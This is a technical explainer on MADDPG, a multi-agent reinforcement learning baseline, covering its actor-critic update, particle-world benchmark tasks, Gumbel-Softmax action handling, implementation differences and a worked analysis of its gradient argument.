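# MADDPG as a baseline for cooperative multi-agent learning, and what its particle-world tasks measure

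## Background: cooperative learning, actors and critics

Multi-agent deep deterministic policy gradient (MADDPG) is an algorithm for training several artificial agents that act simultaneously in a shared environment. Lowe, Wu and colleagues (2017) introduced it in *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments*, along with a set of small two-dimensional tasks. It became a standard baseline for researchers, who would show that their new cooperative learning methods outperformed it, usually on similar tasks. MADDPG is a form of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error, and most of its parts come from earlier work on single agents.

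### Agents, rewards and returns

An agent is whatever makes the decisions: a game player, a robot controller, a simulated disc moving across a plane. At each time step $t$ it receives an observation, picks an action and gets a number, the reward $r_t$. The rule that turns observations into actions is its policy, nowadays usually a neural network, and training consists of changing the network's parameters. The agent should maximise its return, the sum of all rewards from now on, with later rewards counting less:

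$$R_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts about 35% as much as an immediate one, and at $\gamma = 0.99$ about 90% as much.

The standard formal model for several agents with one shared reward is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amato, 2026) defines it as a set of agents, a set of states (complete descriptions of the environment), a set of actions and a set of observations for each agent, three functions, and a horizon or discount factor. The transition function gives the probability of each next state, the reward function gives the team a single number, and the observation function gives the probability of what each agent observes. All three functions depend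 on the joint action, meaning the actions of all agents.

A solution is a joint policy, made up of one local policy per agent that maps the agent's own history of actions and observations to an action. No agent may use what only a teammate has observed, which makes the problem very hard to solve exactly. For example, if two agents each have two actions and two possible observations, each agent can face 7 different observation histories over three steps. Each then has $2^7 = 128$ deterministic policies, and the pair has 16,384. With one more step, the pair has about a billion. Learning methods search this space by sampling and aim for good solutions rather than optimal ones. Many of them, including MADDPG as Lowe and colleagues published it, also drop the history and act on the latest observation alone. Amato warns that such policies can be arbitrarily worse than policies with memory, though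 they do well where little is hidden.

Lowe and colleagues worked in a more general setting, the partially observable Markov game, in which each agent has its own reward function and the agents may be opponents. The cooperative problem is the special case in which all agents have the same reward function.

### Values, gradients, actor and critic

Most reinforcement learning methods rely on an action-value function, written $Q$. For a policy $\pi$, $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following $\pi$ from then on. It satisfies a recursion, the Bellman equation:

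$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,r + \gamma\, Q^\pi(s',a')\,\right]$$

where $s'$ is the next state and $a'$ the action that $\pi$ picks there. The recursion doubles as a learning rule. After each step the learner compares its old estimate $Q(s,a)$ with $r + \gamma Q(s',a')$, which contains one piece of real information (the reward), and moves the estimate towards it. Q-learning, the classic algorithm of this type, uses the highest-valued next action in place of $a'$. Its policy is then simply to take the action with the highest $Q$.

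Policy gradient methods work on the policy directly. They change its parameters $\theta$ in the direction that raises the expected return $J$:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a|s)\; Q^\pi(s,a)\,\right]$$

A policy gradient update makes each action more likely in proportion to how well things go after it. The simplest version, REINFORCE, measures this with the return that followed the action. This estimate is unbiased but noisy, since bad luck can follow a good action. Subtracting a number that does not depend on the action, such as the average value of the state, reduces the noise without changing the gradient on average. This number is also called a baseline, but the term here is unrelated to a baseline in the sense of a rival method.

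An actor-critic method combines the two approaches. One network, the actor, is the policy. A second network, the critic, learns a value function, and its estimates replace raw returns in the actor's updates. The critic is needed only during training, because the actor alone picks the actions.

Methods also differ in which data they can use. An on-policy method learns only from data that the current policy produced, and discards that data after the update. An off-policy method can learn from old data, including data from a different policy. Off-policy methods therefore tend to need fewer steps in the environment, which matters when simulation is slow.

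### DDPG: the single-agent parent

Q-learning has to find the best action at every step. This is easy with five possible actions, but with continuous actions, such as the force on a joint, it means solving an optimisation problem each time. Dividing the range into a few settings does not help much. Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues (2015) point out in *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning* that an arm with seven joints and only three settings per joint already has 2,187 actions. Their algorithm, deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), avoids the search by training an actor $\mu$ that outputs one action for each state.

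1. The agent takes the action $\mu(s)$ plus some random noise, so that it explores. It stores the transition $(s, a, r, s')$ in a replay buffer, a large store that drops its oldest entries when full.
2. The algorithm draws a random batch of transitions from the buffer.
3. For each one it computes a target, $y = r + \gamma\, Q'(s', \mu'(s'))$, and adjusts the critic to shrink the squared error $(Q(s,a) - y)^2$.
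4. It adjusts the actor by the chain rule. The critic gives the slope of $Q$ with respect to the action, and the actor's parameters move so that its output shifts up that slope.
5. The networks $Q'$ and $\mu'$ in step 3 are target networks, slow copies of the critic and the actor. Their parameters follow the originals by $\theta' \leftarrow \tau\theta + (1-\tau)\theta'$, with $\tau$ much smaller than 1.

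The buffer is needed because neural network training assumes roughly independent samples, and consecutive moments in an episode resemble each other. Without the target networks, every update to the critic would also change the values it is being trained to match. With $\tau = 0.01$, a copy needs about 70 updates to cover half the distance to a fixed network. This slows learning, but Lillicrap and colleagues found that DDPG did very poorly in many environments without target networks. With them, it solved more than 20 simulated physics tasks using a single set of hyperparameters, the settings chosen before training, such as learning rates, network sizes and $\tau$.

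### Why several learners are harder than one

The obvious way to train a team is independent learning, in which each agent runs its own copy of a single-agent algorithm and treats its teammates as part of the environment. This approach has two problems.

The first is non-stationarity. Teammates change their behaviour as they learn, so the same action in the same situation has different consequences at different points in training. Convergence proofs for Q-learning assume that this does not happen. It also makes old data in the replay buffer misleading, because the data was collected when the teammates followed different policies. According to Amato, some early work on independent deep Q-learning disabled the buffer because results were better without it. OpenAI's *Learning to cooperate, compete, and communicate* (2017), a blog post that accompanied MADDPG, describes a task in which one agent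 must direct another by messages. The speaker's early messages were inconsistent, so the listener often learned to ignore them. The speaker then had no feedback about whether its messages were right, and training seldom recovered.

The second problem is credit assignment, or working out which agents earned a shared reward. An agent that does something useless just as a teammate scores may become more likely to do it again. A useful action can likewise be discouraged if the team does badly at that moment. Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017), in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, give the example of a two-player football team rewarded for goals. Once one player is the better scorer, shots by the other lower the team's average, so the weaker player learns not to shoot. They call this the "lazy agent" problem, and they observed it in a fully centralised learner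 that controlled both agents as one, so centralising control does not by itself solve the problem.

Shared rewards also make policy gradients noisier. Lowe and colleagues consider $N$ agents who each choose between two actions at even odds and get a reward only when all choose alike. They state that the chance of a single sampled gradient pointing in the right direction shrinks in proportion to $0.5^N$. This holds only if just one of the two unanimous choices is rewarded, in which case the chance is 1 in 8 for three agents and about 1 in 1,000 for ten. If both are rewarded equally, their contributions to the gradient cancel at even odds, so the true gradient is zero and there is no right direction.

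### Training together, acting apart

Most cooperative learning happens in simulators, where the experimenter has access to everything. Centralised training with decentralised execution uses this access to let agents share any information while they learn, but afterwards each acts on its own observations. Full centralisation, with one controller for the whole team, needs constant communication, and the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents, so ten agents with five actions each have nearly ten million.

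The main methods that papers set beside MADDPG differ in what they share during training.

- Independent learning shares nothing in its pure form: each agent has its own policy and value estimates, which use local information only.
- Value decomposition networks (VDN), the method of Sunehag and colleagues, learn one $Q$ per agent such that their sum approximates the team's $Q$, so each agent can maximise its own term.
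- QMIX, from Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2018), in *QMIX*, replaces the sum with a learned mixing network in which a rise in one agent's value can never lower the team's.
- COMA, from Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, uses one centralised critic and credits each agent with the difference between the value of what it did and the average value of what it might have done, with the teammates' actions held fixed.
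- MAPPO combines a centralised critic with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an on-policy method that limits how far a single update can move the policy; independent PPO is the same method with critics that use local information.
- MADDPG extends DDPG, and so is off-policy, by giving each agent a critic that takes in the observations and actions of all agents.

Some of these differences bear directly on coordination. Rashid and colleagues acknowledge that QMIX cannot exactly represent a task in which an agent's best action depends on what the others do at the same moment. Picking a common meeting point without knowing the others' choice is a task of that kind. A MADDPG critic has no such restriction, because it takes the joint action as input. Foerster and colleagues object that MADDPG does not address credit assignment. It has no explicit mechanism for it, true, but each actor follows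 the slope of $Q$ in its own action alone, which already isolates part of its contribution. (The QMIX paper also lists MADDPG among on-policy methods. That is a mistake, as the replay buffer shows.)

Any of the methods listed above can use parameter sharing, in which all agents use one set of network weights. An identifying number is often added to each agent's input so that the agents can still behave differently. The shared network learns from every agent's experience, so a team of three gives it three times as much data per time step. Common implementations of independent PPO share parameters, so despite the name they are not fully independent. When one method in a comparison shares parameters and another does not, some of the difference in their results may come from the sharing.

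Amato describes MADDPG as "no longer widely used" because newer methods such as MAPPO often perform better, though centralised critics have become common. MADDPG's results still matter because many papers use them as a baseline.

### What baselines and benchmarks are for

A benchmark is a fixed task, or set of tasks, with an agreed way of scoring. A baseline is an existing method that researchers run on the benchmark next to their own. Both are necessary because a return means very little on its own. Whether −120 is good, for example, depends on the task. Lillicrap and colleagues scaled their scores so that a random policy got 0 and a planner with full access to the simulated physics got 1. A score of 0.9 therefore meant that a method had closed 90% of the gap between the two. On many of the tasks, some DDPG runs scored above 1.

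A rival learning algorithm such as MADDPG is a different sort of anchor because its score depends on hyperparameters that researchers choose. Suppose two methods are equally good and their scores vary with the settings in the same way. One team tries 20 settings for its own method and reports the best result, but runs the rival only once. If all 21 settings are random draws, the team's method wins 20 times out of 21. Published defaults are better than a random draw on the tasks for which they were chosen, but that advantage may disappear on a new task with a different reward scale or number of agents.

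Multi-agent researchers misjudged PPO in this way. *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative, Multi-Agent Games* (2021) notes that they rarely used it and suggests two reasons: they believed it needed too much data, and the implementation and tuning habits that suit it with one agent often work badly with several. After simple modifications and little tuning, PPO reached final scores competitive with those of off-policy methods on four cooperative benchmarks, including MADDPG's own particle tasks. If the second reason is right, some of PPO's poor reputation came from its settings. Settings may also explain why MADDPG at its defaults loses to a method whose inventors tuned it for the task, and only a run with MADDPG tuned as well can settle whether they do.

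## How MADDPG works, step by step

MADDPG gives every agent an actor and a critic, plus a slowly updated target copy of each, so a team of three has twelve networks. Agent $i$'s actor $\mu_i$ maps the agent's own observation $o_i$ to an action $a_i$. The agent's critic $Q_i$ takes in state information $\mathbf{x}$ and the actions of all $N$ agents, and estimates agent $i$'s expected return. In the simplest case, $\mathbf{x}$ is all the observations concatenated, $(o_1, \dots, o_N)$, though Lowe and colleagues also allow extra state information.

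### One training cycle

The cycle is the DDPG cycle with a joint action in place of a single one.

1. Each agent computes $\mu_i(o_i)$, adds exploration noise, and acts.
2. The algorithm stores the joint transition $(\mathbf{x}, a_1, \dots, a_N, r_1, \dots, r_N, \mathbf{x}')$ in the replay buffer, where $\mathbf{x}'$ is the situation one step later.
3. For each agent $i$ in turn, it draws a random batch of $S$ transitions.
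4. It asks all the target actors what they would do in the next situation and computes a target $y$ for each transition.
5. It adjusts agent $i$'s critic towards those targets.
6. It adjusts agent $i$'s actor so that the critic's estimate goes up.
7. When every agent has had its turn, it moves all the target networks a small step towards the networks they copy.

The target in step 4 is

$$y = r_i + \gamma\, Q_i'(\mathbf{x}', a_1', \dots, a_N'), \qquad a_k' = \mu_k'(o_k')$$

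Here $r_i$ is the reward agent $i$ received, $\gamma$ is the discount factor, and primes on $Q$ and $\mu$ mark target networks. Each $a_k'$ is the action that agent $k$'s target actor picks from its next observation $o_k'$. Step 5 minimises the critic loss, the mean squared gap between estimate and target over the batch:

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi_i) = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{j=1}^{S}\left(Q_i(\mathbf{x}^j, a_1^j, \dots, a_N^j) - y^j\right)^2$$

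The superscript $j$ numbers the transitions in the batch, and $\phi_i$ stands for the critic's parameters. (Lowe and colleagues write $\theta_i$ for the parameters of both networks, which is confusing.) Step 6 follows the gradient

$$\nabla_{\theta_i} J \approx \frac{1}{S}\sum_{j=1}^{S} \nabla_{\theta_i}\mu_i(o_i^j)\; \nabla_{a_i} Q_i(\mathbf{x}^j, a_i, a_{-i}^j)$$

where $J$ is agent $i$'s expected return, $\theta_i$ stands for its actor's parameters and $a_{-i}^j$ for the teammates' actions in transition $j$. The algorithm takes the slope at the action that agent $i$'s actor would choose now, $\mu_i(o_i^j)$. This is DDPG's chain rule again, except that the critic's slope is taken in agent $i$'s own action while the teammates' actions stay fixed.

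The 2017 paper writes the target actions as functions of the current observation $o_k$. This must be a slip, because $Q_i'$ evaluates the next situation. OpenAI's released trainer uses the next observations, as seen in the copy included with a later project, *Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Effective Coverage Control with Connectivity Constraints*. The code listing in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook-style treatment, does the same.

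Both pieces of code also multiply the second term of the target by $(1 - \text{done})$, which the paper's equation lacks. This factor removes the future value when an episode reaches a terminal state. It has no effect on the particle tasks, because done is always false there and the training script resets the world after 25 steps. The critic therefore learns the value of a task that never ends. At $\gamma = 0.95$, steps after the 25th account for about 28% of the value of a constant reward, measured from the first step of an episode.

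### One update by hand

Take a single transition with invented numbers. The reward is −2.4, $\gamma$ is 0.95, and the target critic values the next joint action at −20. Then

$$y = -2.4 + 0.95 \times (-20) = -21.4$$

If the critic's current estimate is −19, it is 2.4 above the target of −21.4, and the squared error is 5.76. (The error is the same size as the reward only by coincidence.) The derivative of the squared error with respect to the estimate is $2 \times 2.4 = 4.8$, which is positive, so gradient descent lowers the estimate towards the target. One step covers only part of the distance, and the other samples in the batch also change the same weights in the same update.

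MADDPG updates the actor using only the slope of the critic's estimate with respect to the action, so this error doesn't show which way the actor will move. REINFORCE with a value baseline, by contrast, makes an action less likely when it turns out worse than expected. Suppose the action is a single number, a push to the right, and the actor is $\mu(o) = \theta o$, with $\theta = 0.4$ and $o = 0.5$. The push is then 0.2. If the critic's estimate rises by 3 for each extra unit of push, the gradient for $\theta$ is $0.5 \times 3 = 1.5$. With a step size of 0.01, $\theta$ becomes 0.415, the push becomes 0.2075, and the predicted value rises by about 0.02. If the slope were negative, the push would shrink.

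The actor learns from the critic's gradient with respect to its action, so a lower-than-expected reward affects the actor only after the critic has updated its estimates around that action. The actor follows this gradient even when it is wrong.

In the actor's gradient, agent $i$'s own action comes from its current policy, but the teammates' actions $a_k^j$ come from the buffer. CleanMARL's *Multi-Agent Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient*, the documentation of a recent reimplementation, states this explicitly, and OpenAI's trainer works the same way. If a teammate went left in a stored transition but would now go right, the update still improves agent $i$'s action as a partner to the left move. The critic can evaluate that pair of actions correctly, but the actor does not receive the teammate's action as input, so it learns a compromise over everything the teammate did in similar situations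 while the buffer was filling. When agents have to pick the same landmark, some of that history may be out of date.

### Input sizes in three-agent Spread

The networks are small. OpenAI's *Multi-Agent Particle Environment* (2018), the code for the particle tasks, builds each agent's observation in Spread from these numbers:

| Part of the observation | Numbers |
|---|---|
| Own velocity | 2 |
| Own position | 2 |
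| Relative positions of three landmarks | 6 |
| Relative positions of two teammates | 4 |
| Messages from two teammates | 4 |
| Total | 18 |

Agents in Spread cannot send messages, so the last four numbers in each observation are always zero. An action has five values, one for doing nothing and four for the directions of movement, so the actor has 18 inputs and 5 outputs. The trainer joins all the observations and actions to form the critic's input, which gives the critic $3 \times (18 + 5) = 69$ inputs and one output. With two hidden layers of 64 units, the default in the released code, each actor has 5,701 parameters and each critic has 8,705. The team has 43,218 parameters in total, excluding the target copies.

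The same trainer can run plain DDPG for comparison. The only change is that each critic takes just its own agent's observation and action, which cuts its input from 69 numbers to 23.

Most of the 69 inputs are redundant. The physical state is fully described by 18 numbers, which are the positions and velocities of the three agents and the positions of the three landmarks. Each agent's observation already contains all of these except its teammates' velocities. In Spread, the critic therefore receives only its teammates' four velocity components and ten action values beyond what the agent already has.

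Lowe and colleagues note one downside, which is that the critic's input grows linearly with the number of agents, depending on what $\mathbf{x}$ contains. In Spread it grows faster, because each observation also gets longer. With $N$ agents and $N$ landmarks, an observation has $6N$ numbers, so the critic has $N(6N + 5)$ inputs, or 246 in the six-agent version that Lowe and colleagues also tested.

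### Why every agent has its own critic

Separate critics let each agent have its own reward function, as the Markov game setting allows. A predator and its prey, for example, get different rewards from the same joint action, so one value estimate cannot be correct for both. COMA is designed for teams that share a reward, so it needs only one critic.

On a fully cooperative task, the separate critics are redundant. When OpenAI's environment code marks a task as collaborative, as it does Spread and Speaker-Listener, it adds up the agents' individual rewards and gives each agent the total. The critics then have the same rewards, inputs and target actors, so the correct value estimate is the same for all of them. They differ only in their random initial weights and the batches they are trained on. Each actor learns from its own critic, and MADDPG doesn't average the critics' estimates. With three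 agents, value learning therefore takes three times the computation without producing a better estimate.

Later writers treat the number of critics as a free choice in this setting. *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024) describes cooperative actor-critic methods with one actor per agent and either one critic per agent or a shared critic. The review *Distributed Reinforcement Learning for Robot Teams* (2022) says a single centralised critic is often sufficient when there is one joint reward.

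### Two optional parts: learned models and ensembles

The 2017 paper contains two additions that seldom appear when other researchers use MADDPG as a baseline.

The first removes the need to know the other agents' policies. Computing $y$ takes every agent's target actor, and an agent may not have access to those. Agent $i$ can instead keep its own model $\hat\mu_i^j$ of each other agent $j$, and train it to predict that agent's actions by minimising

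$$\mathcal{L}(\psi_i^j) = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \hat\mu_i^j(a_j \mid o_j) + \lambda H(\hat\mu_i^j)\right]$$

The parameters of the model are $\psi_i^j$. The first term raises the probability that the model assigns to the action agent $j$ took. The second, the entropy $H$ with a small weight $\lambda$, keeps the predicted distribution from becoming too concentrated. Before each critic update, agent $i$ updates the model with one gradient step on the latest samples, then uses a slowly updated copy of the model in place of agent $j$'s target actor. A team of three needs six such models, two per agent.

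Lowe and colleagues tried this on Speaker-Listener with $\lambda = 0.001$. The agents reached the same success rate as with the true policies, and learning was not much slower, even though the speaker's model of the listener stayed fairly far from the real listener. Because this is one easy task with two agents, the result shows little more than that the approximation can be good enough. The method also removes only the need to know the other agents' policies, so each agent still needs everyone's observations and actions.

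The second addition, policy ensembles, is meant mainly for competition, where an agent can overfit to one opponent and fail when the opponent changes. Each agent has $K$ sub-policies instead of one, and the algorithm picks one at random for each agent at the start of each episode. Every sub-policy has its own replay buffer because the sub-policies play in different episodes. The objective is the average return over the $K$ sub-policies, which puts a factor $1/K$ in front of the usual actor gradient.

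Lowe and colleagues tested ensembles of two or three sub-policies, running 1,000 trials per pairing. In physical deception, an adversary must work out which landmark is the real target. Against single-policy agents, a single-policy adversary spent 4.25 frames at the goal and an ensemble adversary spent 5.55. The ensemble adversary's time fell to 4.44 frames when the agents had ensembles too. In keep-away, where the adversary pushes an agent off a landmark, the corresponding gain was small, from 7.94 frames to 8.35. The paper's text names cooperative navigation as one of the ensemble tasks, but its results table lists physical deception instead, which fits the stated focus on competition. These results don't show whether ensembles help a purely cooperative team.

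Most baseline runs have neither addition because the main code does not include them. The README of the main repository, OpenAI's *Multi-Agent Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient (MADDPG)* (2018), points to a separate download for both. A PyTorch version, *maddpg pytorch*, lists both among the things it does not implement.

### Discrete actions and the Gumbel-Softmax

The actor's gradient requires the derivative of $Q_i$ with respect to the agent's action. This derivative is undefined when the agent chooses among five discrete moves, because there are no actions between "left" and "up". DDPG was designed for continuous actions, so MADDPG uses the Gumbel-Softmax to handle discrete ones.

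The actor outputs one score $\ell_k$ per move, called a logit. For each move one draws a number $u_k$ uniformly between 0 and 1 and turns it into Gumbel noise, $g_k = -\log(-\log u_k)$. Picking the move with the largest $\ell_k + g_k$ is then exactly the same as sampling from the softmax probabilities of the logits. That pick is still a jump. The relaxation replaces it with a smooth function:

$$a_k = \frac{\exp\left((\ell_k + g_k)/T\right)}{\sum_m \exp\left((\ell_m + g_m)/T\right)}$$

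The result is five positive numbers that add up to 1. The temperature $T$ sets how close they are to a one-hot vector, which has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. At a low temperature they are very close, but the gradients become extreme. At a high temperature the gradients are smooth, but all five numbers drift towards 0.2 whatever the logits are, so the estimator is biased because its gradient is computed for a different problem from the one the agent faces.

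A common refinement, the straight-through version, uses the one-hot action everywhere except when computing the gradient, where it uses the relaxed action. *Correcting Experience Replay for Multi-Agent Communication* (2020), for example, handles discrete actions in its MADDPG this way.

### What the released code sends to the environment

The sampling function in OpenAI's own trainer adds noise to the logits and returns their softmax at temperature 1, without rounding the result to a one-hot vector as the straight-through version does. The agent passes this relaxed vector to the environment, and the same vector goes into the replay buffer.

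The environment accepts it. OpenAI describes the particle world as having a discrete action space, but the code computes the force on an agent as

$$F = 5 \times (a_1 - a_2,\; a_3 - a_4)$$

from whatever five numbers it receives, $a_0$ being the "do nothing" entry. It would round them to a one-hot vector first if the task set a particular flag, and Spread does not set it.

For example, suppose the logits are (0, 2, 0, 0, 0), so the actor favours a push to the right, and the noise is (0.3, 0.1, 1.2, −0.5, 0.4). The relaxed action is then about (0.09, 0.55, 0.22, 0.04, 0.10), which gives a force of (1.62, −0.30). A one-hot action from the same draw would give a force of (5, 0), which points in roughly the same direction but is about three times as strong.

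In effect, then, MADDPG at its released settings solves Spread with continuous control. This has several consequences.

The Gumbel-Softmax gradient estimator is biased when an agent trains on relaxed actions but acts with one-hot ones. In MADDPG's particle-world tasks, the environment applies the relaxed action itself and the critic learns from it, so this source of bias is absent.

The trainer adds no separate exploration noise, because the Gumbel noise used to sample actions already makes them vary. The program always samples, so despite the "deterministic" in MADDPG's name, a trained policy still acts noisily during evaluation unless the user changes the code.

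MADDPG's actions also affect how it compares with other methods. A method that picks one of the five moves can apply a force of 5 in one of four directions or no force at all. MADDPG agents can apply anything in between, which should help them hover over a landmark, but they can never quite reach full force and never switch off their noise. I would not guess which effect is larger without running both methods.

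The same holds for messages. In Speaker-Listener, the listener receives the speaker's three-valued message in relaxed form, as a graded vector rather than one of three symbols. In the *maddpg pytorch* version, the speaker sends a one-hot message, so the two programs train agents on slightly different communication problems.

### Alternatives to the Gumbel-Softmax

Grid worlds are less forgiving, since an agent there cannot move a third of a square. Papoudakis and colleagues had found in a benchmarking study that MADDPG did markedly worse in such environments, and suggested the bias of the Gumbel-Softmax as a cause. Tilbury, Christianos and Albrecht (2023), in *Revisiting the Gumbel-Softmax in MADDPG*, tested this by swapping the estimator and leaving the rest of the algorithm almost untouched. They compared five:

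- the straight-through Gumbel-Softmax at temperature 1, which served as the baseline;
- the same estimator at a lower, tuned temperature;
- the same estimator with a temperature that starts high and decays during training;
- Gumbel-Rao, which picks the action first and then averages the gradient over several noise draws that would have led to that pick, so that the gradient is less noisy;
- Gapped Straight-Through, which replaces the noise in the gradient with two fixed adjustments, one that lifts the chosen action's logit level with the highest and one that pushes the other logits at least a set gap below it.

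The nine tasks were seven versions of Level-Based Foraging, in which agents collect food on a grid, and two of Multi-Robot Warehouse, in which robots fetch shelves. Each run lasted 5 to 7.5 million time steps, with five seeds per combination. The MADDPG settings came mostly from Papoudakis and colleagues. Tilbury and colleagues tuned each estimator's own parameters on one task per environment and reused those values on the other tasks. The table gives the highest mean return during training for five of the nine tasks.

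| Task | Temperature 1 | Lower temperature | Decaying temperature | Gumbel-Rao | Gapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging, 8×8, 2 agents, fully observable | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Foraging, 10×10, 3 agents, fully observable | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| Foraging, 15×15, 4 agents, 5 food items | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| Warehouse, 2 agents | 1.37 | 1.37 | 1.50 | 1.37 | 1.40 |
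| Warehouse, 4 agents | 2.68 | 3.18 | 2.23 | 3.17 | 4.16 |

The choice of estimator made little difference on the easy tasks. On the harder ones, the gapped estimator did best, with a return 55% above the baseline in the four-agent warehouse. It beat the baseline significantly on five of the nine tasks. The decaying temperature tended to do worse than the baseline, though Tilbury and colleagues say they may have chosen its start and end points badly. The gapped estimator takes about 2.6 times as long per relaxation, but that figure covers only this operation, not training as a whole.

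As the second column shows, lowering the temperature alone raised the return in the four-agent warehouse from 2.68 to 3.18, about a third of the gap between the baseline and the gapped estimator. The 95% intervals are wide (±0.49 and ±0.60), so this fraction is rough. Still, some of the new estimator's apparent advantage comes from comparing it with an untuned baseline.

The results support the idea that the estimator limits MADDPG's performance in hard grid worlds. They don't apply to the particle tasks, at least not when those are run with OpenAI's code. Tilbury and colleagues write that MADDPG uses the straight-through version of the estimator, which is true of their own program and several others but not of OpenAI's trainer.

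### How implementations differ

"MADDPG" in a results table can refer to rather different programs. OpenAI restructured even the official code after the paper was published, and warns that results may differ from those in the paper.

Some of the differences are small. The paper updates the target networks after all agents have been updated, while the trainer updates each agent's target networks immediately after that agent. Since target networks move by only 1% each time, this can hardly matter. The trainer also limits the size of each gradient and adds a small penalty on large logits, which discourages the actor from committing fully to one move. Neither feature is in the paper's algorithm. Both spread to *maddpg pytorch*, which was nearly finished when OpenAI's code came out, because its developer added them to match.

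CleanMARL departs further by using one critic for the whole team, unless agents have individual rewards, and by sharing parameters among its actors. On three-agent Spread, it therefore trains two networks, compared with six in OpenAI's code, again not counting target copies. It also offers recurrent actors, which carry a memory from step to step. Lowe and colleagues said their method would work with such actors.

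| | 2017 paper | OpenAI's code | CleanMARL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critics | One per agent | One per agent | One shared, if the reward is shared |
| Actors | One per agent | One per agent | One set of weights |
| Memory in the actor | None in the experiments | None | Optional |
| Replay buffer holds | Single transitions | Single transitions | Whole episodes |
| Exploration | Noise added to the action | Gumbel noise only | Gumbel noise |
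| Discrete actions when acting | Gumbel-Softmax, described for messages only | Relaxed | One-hot |

Other libraries configure MADDPG differently. The example configuration in AgileRL's *Multi-Agent Training* uses Ornstein-Uhlenbeck noise, random noise that drifts smoothly from step to step, and gives the critic a learning rate ten times the actor's. OpenAI's code uses one learning rate for both. AgileRL also trains a population of four and mutates network structures and hyperparameters during training, so a run with that configuration includes automatic tuning that a default run of OpenAI's code does not.

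## What a centralised critic gains and what it costs

Lowe and colleagues argued for a critic that takes in every agent's actions because it makes the environment stationary and because ordinary policy gradients become ineffective as the team grows. Both arguments are partly right, but they make a weaker case for such a critic than they seem to.

### Stationarity

The stationarity argument rests on an identity. For any two sets of policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$,

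$$P(s' \mid s, a_1, \dots, a_N, \pi_1, \dots, \pi_N) = P(s' \mid s, a_1, \dots, a_N) = P(s' \mid s, a_1, \dots, a_N, \pi_1', \dots, \pi_N')$$

Which policies produced the agents' actions makes no difference once all the actions are known, but it can matter to an agent that knows only its own action.

Suppose two agents each choose landmark A or B, and both get a reward of 1 if they match. Agent 2 chose A 90% of the time while the replay buffer was filling, but now chooses it 20% of the time. A critic that takes only agent 1's action as input learns from the old data that A is worth 0.9, when it is now worth 0.2. A centralised critic learns that (A, A) is worth 1 and (A, B) is worth 0. Those values are still correct after agent 2's policy changes, which is an advantage for a method that learns from old data.

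The example has only one step, though. If the agents choose again in a second round, with $\gamma = 0.95$, the value of playing (A, A) in the first round is 1 plus 0.95 times the chance of a match in the second. If each agent independently chooses A 90% of the time, that chance is 0.82 and the value is about 1.78. If each chooses A half the time, the value is about 1.48. The environment and the first joint action are the same in both cases, but the value differs because the agents will act differently later. In MADDPG, this later behaviour affects the critic's target because the target actors supply the next actions. The identity covers only transitions, so the critic's target still changes as the actors learn.

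DDPG has the same difficulty with a single agent, since its own policy changes too. A centralised critic therefore reduces the team's learning problem to roughly the single-agent one, except that $N$ policies are changing instead of one. MADDPG also recomputes the next actions whenever it draws a transition, so even an old transition gets a fairly current target. Lyu, Xiao and colleagues (2021) argue similarly in *Contrasting Centralized and Decentralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that non-stationarity affects both kinds of critic, but that a centralised one handles it better because its targets do not fluctuate with teammates' unseen actions.

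The argument also applies only to the critic. Agent 1's actor never receives agent 2's action as input, so when agent 2 switches from A to B, the actor's environment changes as much as it did under independent learning.

The 2017 paper's comparison with DDPG is the most direct evidence of a gain from a centralised critic, because the two methods differ in the critic's inputs. On Speaker-Listener, Lowe and colleagues report that the listener reached the right landmark in 84.0% of episodes with MADDPG and 32.0% with DDPG. The difference was much smaller on three-agent Spread, where the average distance was 1.767 with MADDPG and 1.858 with DDPG, though MADDPG agents collided 44% less often.

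### Proposition 1, worked for two agents

The gradient argument is the paper's Proposition 1. Each of $N$ agents picks action 1 with probability $\theta_i$ and action 0 otherwise, starting at $\theta_i = 0.5$, and the agents get a reward of 1 only if they all choose the same action. The probability that a sampled policy gradient points in the right direction, meaning that it has a positive inner product with the true gradient, then shrinks as $0.5^N$.

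For two agents the expected reward is $J = \theta_1\theta_2 + (1-\theta_1)(1-\theta_2)$, so $\partial J / \partial \theta_1 = 2\theta_2 - 1$, which is zero at $\theta_2 = 0.5$. By symmetry, $\partial J / \partial \theta_2$ is zero at $\theta_1 = 0.5$. The true gradient is therefore zero when both parameters are 0.5, so no sampled gradient can have a positive inner product with it, and the probability in the proposition is 0 instead of a quarter.

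The proof in the appendix avoids this by changing the reward halfway through, from one given when all actions are equal to one given only when all actions are 1. The objective is then $J = \theta_1\theta_2$, and the true gradient is (0.5, 0.5). When both actions are equally likely, the sampled gradient is $+2R$ for an agent that played 1 and $-2R$ for an agent that played 0, where $R$ is the reward. The paper drops the factor of 2, which does not affect the direction. The table lists every case.

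| Actions | Chance | Sampled gradient, any match pays | Sampled gradient, only (1, 1) pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1/4 | (2, 2) | (2, 2) |
| (0, 0) | 1/4 | (−2, −2) | (0, 0) |
| (1, 0) | 1/4 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| (0, 1) | 1/4 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Average | | (0, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) |

With the second reward, the $0.5^N$ result holds exactly, but the other three samples are zero rather than wrong, so they leave the agents' policies unchanged. The difficulty is a shortage of information, whereas "probability of a correct step" wrongly suggests that agents are usually pushed the wrong way.

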